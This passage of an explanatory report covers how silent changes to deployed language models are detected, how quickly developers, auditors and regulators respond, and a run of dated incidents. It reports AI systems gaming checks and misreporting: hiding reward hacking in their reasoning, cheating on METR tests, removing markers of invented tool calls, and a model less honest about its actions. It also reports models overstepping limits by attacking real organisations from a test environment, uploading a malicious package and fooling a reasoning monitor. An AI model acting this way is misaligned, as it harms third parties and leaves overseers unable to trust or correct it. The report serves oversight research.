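A second method needs only the text of the model's replies. With its randomness turned off, a model should always pick the most likely next token. But for some inputs, two tokens are almost tied, and the reply flips between them from one request to the next. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the replies disappears. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for such inputs by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies.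 They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a fixed baseline. Each later check then needs only three replies per prompt.

Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices used for the 14-cent estimate, and the method detected a single training step almost as well. The researchers found usable prompts for about three-quarters of 131 live services. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. The provider Together AI had publicly logged one of these changes, which redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with a similar name.

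Neither method would detect every change. A provider could recognise the strange one-letter requests and answer them from an unchanged copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending 100 ordinary user questions, once each, and comparing the answers with 100 answers per question from a private copy of the model. That copy is a fixed baseline that no provider can retire, but it is available only for open-weight models. The test reliably detected a hidden instruction that removed a model's safety limits. Neither it nor the tests it was compared with reliably detected copies of two models that stored their numbers in 8 bits to save money.

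A change that these methods detect may be harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that a rival test strongly flagged one service because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. The difference mostly disappeared when they put the space back. Chauvin and colleagues saw one service return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably after a superficial change in how it split up text. Their methods can't distinguish a new graphics chip from a new model, let alone a safer model from a more dangerous one. A harmful change can also leave the reply to "x" the same. For example, loosening a safety filter wouldn't affect that reply, because the filter wouldn't have blocked the letter x in the first place.

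An alarm that takes little effort to run is still useful to an auditor who can't run a full set of safety tests every day, because the auditor can use it to decide when to run them. It adds little for developers, who already know when they release a version and need to find out what effect the release had.

### When selection acts on the signal

All these calculations assume that the unwanted behaviour stays as visible as it was at the start. It can become harder to see if developers select versions for looking good on the check itself.

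AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

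If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and didn't mention 46, up from 11. An overseer counting admitted shortcuts would have seen a small improvement, and one counting suspicious words would have seen a very large one. Testing more often, or against a fixed baseline, would have made both more confident that the model had improved.

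This was one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. There, hacking came up about as much at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why it stopped coming up in the first run.

Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when it removed the markers that exposed its invented tool calls. In both cases, selection rewarded passing the check. More cycles make this worse, because each one is another chance to select a version that gets past the check. A developer can keep one set of tests for choosing versions and another for auditing them, but the separation is never complete, because withdrawing a version after a bad audit is also a form of selection. That pressure is probably weak when there is only one yes-or-no decision per release, whereas a penalty inside training acts on every update.

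Another approach is to measure the pressure directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. If the framework works on large models, a developer could look for the cause of silent shortcuts in the training itself instead of inferring it from successive releases.

Models can also behave differently for the people who test them, even without being trained to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. In *user awareness in frontier models*, a study from the research group Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, from film actors to AI safety researchers. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less sure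 that it would act as it said, and it graded answers slightly more harshly.

For some individuals the effect was much larger. Claude was 7.3 points less likely than usual to treat a borderline request as suspicious when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when the user was the linguist Emily Bender. Two people running the same test on the same model could therefore get results 21 points apart, as much as the model in the earlier example drifts over 21 releases. The researchers say the behaviour was not obviously harmful in the situations they tried. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, showed no significant differences in suspicion.

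Reading the model's reasoning would rarely reveal the effect. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models with Askell as the user, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. The study doesn't show why they mentioned it less. Training pressure on the reasoning, as in Google's run, may be the cause, or newer models may write less about such things.

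A fixed baseline cancels out a distortion that affects the old and new versions equally, but the effect of Askell's name changed between versions. It lowered Claude Opus 4.7's grades more than Opus 4.8's, so if she had tested both under her own name, she could have mistaken a weaker reaction to her for more generous grading of everyone.

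## How quickly have AI developers noticed and reversed bad changes?

Some faults get past every test and affect users until the developer notices. AI companies have published accounts, with dates, of several such faults from 2025 and 2026. These faults lasted from 16 hours to about six months before the companies reversed them.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The best-documented case is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

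OpenAI makes such an update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

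Before the release, automated test results generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test liked the new version, but that test was unlikely to catch the fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the new version.

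Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers, though that is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so it's hard to know how many good releases a testers' veto would have stopped.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began, and OpenAI took three of those days to recognise the fault.

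The furniture shop diagnosed its fault before it acted, but OpenAI was able to act first because it had kept the previous version. OpenAI was still working out the causes on 2 May.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. But about a month later it released the faulty o4-mini snapshot without a release note.

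### Grok, July 2025

A fault in a chatbot's instructions can be quicker to stop. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a code change at xAI accidentally brought back old instructions for Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

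Grok's replies were public and plainly unacceptable, so nobody had to compare rates of bad answers to notice the problem. xAI could also turn off the replies without first finding the cause.

### Weeks of complaints without a cause

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. The complaints first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but they came from three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose weaker responses more often than it should have.

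According to dates that Willison quotes from Anthropic, one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the last week. Another ran from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had found the root causes. It published a technical account five days later.

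A fault that affects a small percentage of requests is hard to detect by sampling. Using a dated snapshot of the model would not have protected anyone in this case, because the model had not changed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because longer thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, and it told users about the change. Users soon complained. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic already knew what it had changed, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do.

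On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

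The third change closely resembles the mistake in the invented furniture shop example. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. Anthropic then removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in quality with the instruction in place, and the company withdrew it on 20 April.

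Small, frequent changes make it easier to find the cause of a problem only if the effects of one are clear before the next begins, but these changes overlapped. Each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints seemed to reflect a vague, general decline. The second fault began while Anthropic was still investigating complaints about the first.

InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer, Stella Laurenzo, investigated the change herself by analysing 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Using her old sessions as something like a fixed baseline, she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

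Anthropic said its users' reports enabled it to find and fix the faults. It said it would run broad tests for every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

### A habit that passed to the next model

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include the word "goblin" in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

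ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. One of the reward signals used to train that personality usually gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but the habit spread to other answers too, probably helped by later training on text the models had written.

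OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent not to mention them.

Between the first measurement of the habit and the discovery of its cause, OpenAI released three more models and began training a fourth. This is a small-scale example of the outrunning hypothesis, because the reaction time was longer than the cycle time. OpenAI gave the habit low priority because it was harmless, but a harmful habit that looked trivial at first could have spread in the same way.

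### Intrusions that went unseen for months

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all of them that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

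In these tests, Claude had to break into the network of a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations. Anthropic notified them on 27 July. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

The first search missed some test records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million records and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic therefore took about seven months to detect the January incident, and might not have searched when it did without OpenAI's disclosure.

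The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so people would have had time to intervene, and Anthropic says that live monitoring would have helped. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after roughly an hour, but 15 computers had already run it.

Anthropic also revised its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, citing Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on Claude's statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would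 also have missed the Mythos 5 run, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

A smaller incident also took months to become known. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

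Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a wider review of unintended actions that it judged to have had minimal effects (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A catch before release

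OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within what the user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

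In 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults like these as grounds for blocking a launch. No user had to wait for a rollback, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. But OpenAI found the problem by comparing neighbouring versions, which works for a sharp drop but can miss a slow decline.

### Loud faults and quiet ones

The table lists the cases in the order they began, and adds the Extended thinking setting that OpenAI shortened by mistake in January 2026.

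| Fault | Began | First signal | Developer recognised it | Stopped or reversed | Full public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's testers, before release | 27 April | 28–29 April (5 days) | 2 May |
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | Not stated | 8 July | 8 July (16 hours) | July |
| Claude serving bugs | 5 August 2025 | Users, in August | Early September | 4 September for the longest (30 days) | 17 September |
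| Goblins in GPT models | November 2025 or earlier | Users and a safety researcher | November; cause found about March 2026 | Partly, from March 2026 | 29 April 2026 |
| Shortened Extended thinking | 10 January 2026 | Not stated | By 4 February | 4 February (25 days) | 4 February |
| Claude's test intrusions | January 2026 | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's disclosure | 23–24 July; fourth case in August | 23 July (about 6 months) | 30 July and 9 September |
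| Claude Code's lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after | Known from the start | 7 April (34 days) | 23 April |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | By 10 April | 10 April (15 days) | 23 April |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic's broader tests, after users' complaints | By 20 April | 20 April (4 days) | 23 April |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | By 7 October | Single act | 9 October |
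| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released | OpenAI's tests | September 2026 | Release cancelled | 28 September |

Some faults are easy for many people to see and object to at once. Companies stopped the two most conspicuous of these, Grok's and GPT-4o's, within five days. The response was similarly quick for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 with hidden safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models. After public complaints, Anthropic apologised and decided within days to make the safeguards visible, according to Fortune.

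Faults that drew few or no complaints took weeks or months to deal with, and how many complaints a fault draws has little to do with how much harm it does. The intrusions were the most serious incidents in the table, but the victims didn't complain because they didn't know about them. A developer's own monitoring can reveal a fault that users don't report, as it did with the o4-mini snapshot.

These reaction times are probably too short to represent all faults, because they leave out drift that nobody has noticed yet. The seven-year figure for company lifetimes was too short for the same reason, since it left out companies that were still running. Companies also rarely write up small faults that they fix within an hour, which makes the published times look longer than they should. But the unnoticed faults matter more for judging whether selection moves faster than oversight.

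Anthropic ran 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were still off in February 2026, when the company published its first report on the risks of its models. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely to have done harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it has corrected the report's risk rating from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist.

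The search of 481 million records is better evidence that few serious intrusions remain undiscovered. Anthropic could run it because it knew what to look for, such as public internet addresses. A slow change in a model's tone or judgement leaves no such marker to search for.

The table is also a poor way to compare companies. Six of the eleven rows are about Anthropic, which may reflect how much it publishes more than how often it fails.

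### What a rollback does not undo

According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback changed later answers but did not help anyone who had already quit a job or sent an angry message with the model's encouragement. Neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions any attempt to reach such people. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, such as better use of newer data.

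Work done with a faulty tool also remains after the tool is fixed. Anthropic reset Claude Code subscribers' usage limits in April 2026, which made up for some of the allowance they had wasted. But the code Claude wrote after losing track of its reasoning was still in their projects, and only they could find and repair it.

Stopping the cybersecurity tests could not reverse the intrusions either. Claude Opus 4.7 had copied data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of its records. Mythos 5 had used one victim's passwords to get into a security company's database. The victims had to repair their own systems, with Anthropic's help, and could start only once they knew about the intrusions.

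A faulty version can also pass its fault to later models through the data it produces. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples, so withdrawing the Nerdy personality did not remove its influence. The thumbs-up ratings for the flattering version of GPT-4o pose the same problem, because training on them would reward flattery again.

Some of that data is outside the developer's control. After xAI removed Grok's old instructions, its newer model, Grok 4, still called itself "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. Willison quotes the company's explanation and its fix, which was to change the system prompt again to instruct Grok not to base its answers on what earlier versions had said.

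## How quickly do auditors and regulators act?

Auditors and regulators usually start responding later than the developer and know less about the model. A developer can reverse a bad change at any time, but an auditor first needs the developer's permission to examine the model, and a regulator needs a law that lets it act.

Technology tends to change faster than the law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The law professor Gary Marchant argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with two colleagues, that this happens because many laws assume that technology stands still and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating them.

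David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission from the early days of cars, which thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

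The second half of the dilemma doesn't apply well to a single model version, since OpenAI needed only about a day to return users to the old GPT-4o. It applies better to what people build around AI systems, such as products, habits and the companies' own release schedules.

### How many days auditors get

Outside evaluators often have about a week with a new model before its release. Most of the table comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The last row comes from METR (2026).

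| Model | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
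| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Companies often don't publish these durations, so the ten cases may not be typical. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Only the GPT-5 evaluation could have met that standard, and only if METR's access lasted until release day.

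Evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They rely on existing tests because they don't have time to design new ones or repeat those that fail. For example, Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long.

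Giving evaluators more time also has a drawback, because a model can change so much over 20 business days that the version they tested differs from the one the company releases.

Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, which is half the recent gap between Claude Opus releases and longer than the 20 to 23 days between Google's latest Flash models. An auditor who spent the full 28 days on every Flash model would need at least two teams.

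METR doesn't try to evaluate every model. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluations that METR carried out with developers between August 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least 14 numbered GPT and Claude Opus models during that period.

Extra days would not have made METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol reliable. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied to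 conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

### What auditors can see

In most evaluations, outsiders send a model questions and read its answers. The developer decides how much more they see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that few outsiders have seen a company's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether its safeguards work.

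METR reviewed two sections of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August 2026, with very different access for each review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

For the other section, on AI that automates research, METR saw extensive private data. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Maier 2026, *Both Columns, One Vendor*). If METR is right,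 Anthropic may have released both models without recognising that the threshold had already been crossed.

Readers can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation anyway.

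Independent evaluators' access is improving quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

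Placing auditors inside AI companies doesn't solve every problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. He also worries that auditors who drink with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. He thinks that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that there are not enough qualified people.

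Even a completed audit may change little. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), and judged 179 findings to be significant risks. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. The true figure is probably lower, because companies may have fixed some faults without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. Governments took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

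### From a draft law to an order

A regulator's reaction time has several parts, and some of them are much slower than others.

Writing the law usually takes longest. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Bringing a law into effect adds time. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI has already retired one of them, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December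 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

American states have moved faster, partly by copying one another. California's governor signed a law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) in September 2025, and New York's signed a similar one that December. The Illinois legislature passed its version on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and the governor signed it on 7 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Illinois kept most of the earlier text and added yearly outside audits, but these don't start until January 2028, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Krywko reports that nobody has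 yet settled what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves.

The developer must publish a version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Voluntary pledges can be quicker still, though breaking one is not illegal. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Seven weeks later OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors and presented them as keeping that pledge, according to Mowshowitz.

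Reporting deadlines look short by comparison. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to KPMG. New York allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours.

In Illinois, however, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in January 2026. A 72-hour deadline would then have allowed three more days to report it. The deadline might not have applied, because the laws' examples of critical incidents include catastrophes, thefts of a model that lead to injury or death, and models that deceive their developers to escape control. Anthropic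 found no attempt at concealment. The flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o would be even less likely to count as a critical incident.

Changing these definitions also takes time. California relies on recommendations to its legislature, while New York's regulator can make rules, so New York should be able to adapt sooner.

Regulators can order a change quickly if a law already exists and the fault is obvious. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, using privacy law that dated from 2018. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes, and reopened the service on 28 April. The AI Act now lets the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but has no procedure for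 taking a model off the market.

The table compares these times with two selection cycles, a new Claude Opus every 56 days and a new rewrite in AIDE² every 1.9 hours. It assumes that both continue without a break.

| What takes the time | Time | Opus releases | AIDE² rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 21 | 15,000 |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to enforcement for general-purpose models | 24 months | 13 | 9,000 |
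| Illinois, signature to start of audit duty | 18 months | 10 | 6,700 |
| METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models | 113 days | 2 | 1,400 |
| US accord, signature to OpenAI's agreements with assessors | 48 days | almost one | 610 |
| 20 business days of testing | 28 days | half of one | 350 |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | a quarter of one | 190 |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | 10 days | a fifth of one | 120 |
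| Incident report in New York or Illinois | 3 days | a twentieth of one | 37 |

Regulators can therefore use an existing rule to act on a bad release of a large model while the model is still in use. No regulator could respond to individual cycles of an automated search, and a new law takes longer than most models stay in use.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many of these timelines start when a company releases a model, but companies use their best models internally first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy a growing number of systems this way, possibly for the systems' entire lifetimes, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to a company if it keeps the model secret than if it sells access.

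An automated search inside a company can produce and discard hundreds of model variants, which never reach the tests that evaluators run before a launch. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In Illinois, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The discarded variants might never appear in these reports.

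Models used only internally can still do harm, as when OpenAI models in a test environment entered Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a model could tamper with its successor's training, and that the fault would pass to later models before any outsider saw either version.

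The legal gap around internal use of AI models is smaller than it looks. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use, and some covered it explicitly. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). Incident reports there must state whether internal use was involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the summaries and reports include only what the developer has noticed and chosen to disclose.

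Auditors have begun to examine AI companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable ones, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it in May. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

### Rules for processes instead of versions

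Perhaps the law doesn't need to keep up with each version. A rule that every developer must test for dangerous abilities, record the results and report accidents stays the same however many models come out. John Bailey argues this in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's version, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state gains the means to check. The disclosures also give legislators information for the next law, which eases Collingridge's dilemma.

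The weakness of auditing a process is that a company can follow it faithfully and still get a bad result. An auditor who checked the furniture shop would have found that it ran its weekly test as promised and kept the winner. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. It may also be unclear which changes count as substantial modifications. OpenAI updated GPT-4o six times in nine months, and the company had expected the flattering update to be subtle.

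The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more demanding process rule for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device has to apply again. The FDA's target for the most common kind of review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes along with the device. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

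A plan has three parts: a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program flags possible strokes in brain scans, and its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners and plans to retrain the program on images from them. The manufacturer can release a new version only if it finds at least 95 of every 100 strokes in a set of scans that the program has never trained on, and does no worse than the original on the old scanners. A version that passes can go out the same week, and the manufacturer tells hospitals what has changed. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

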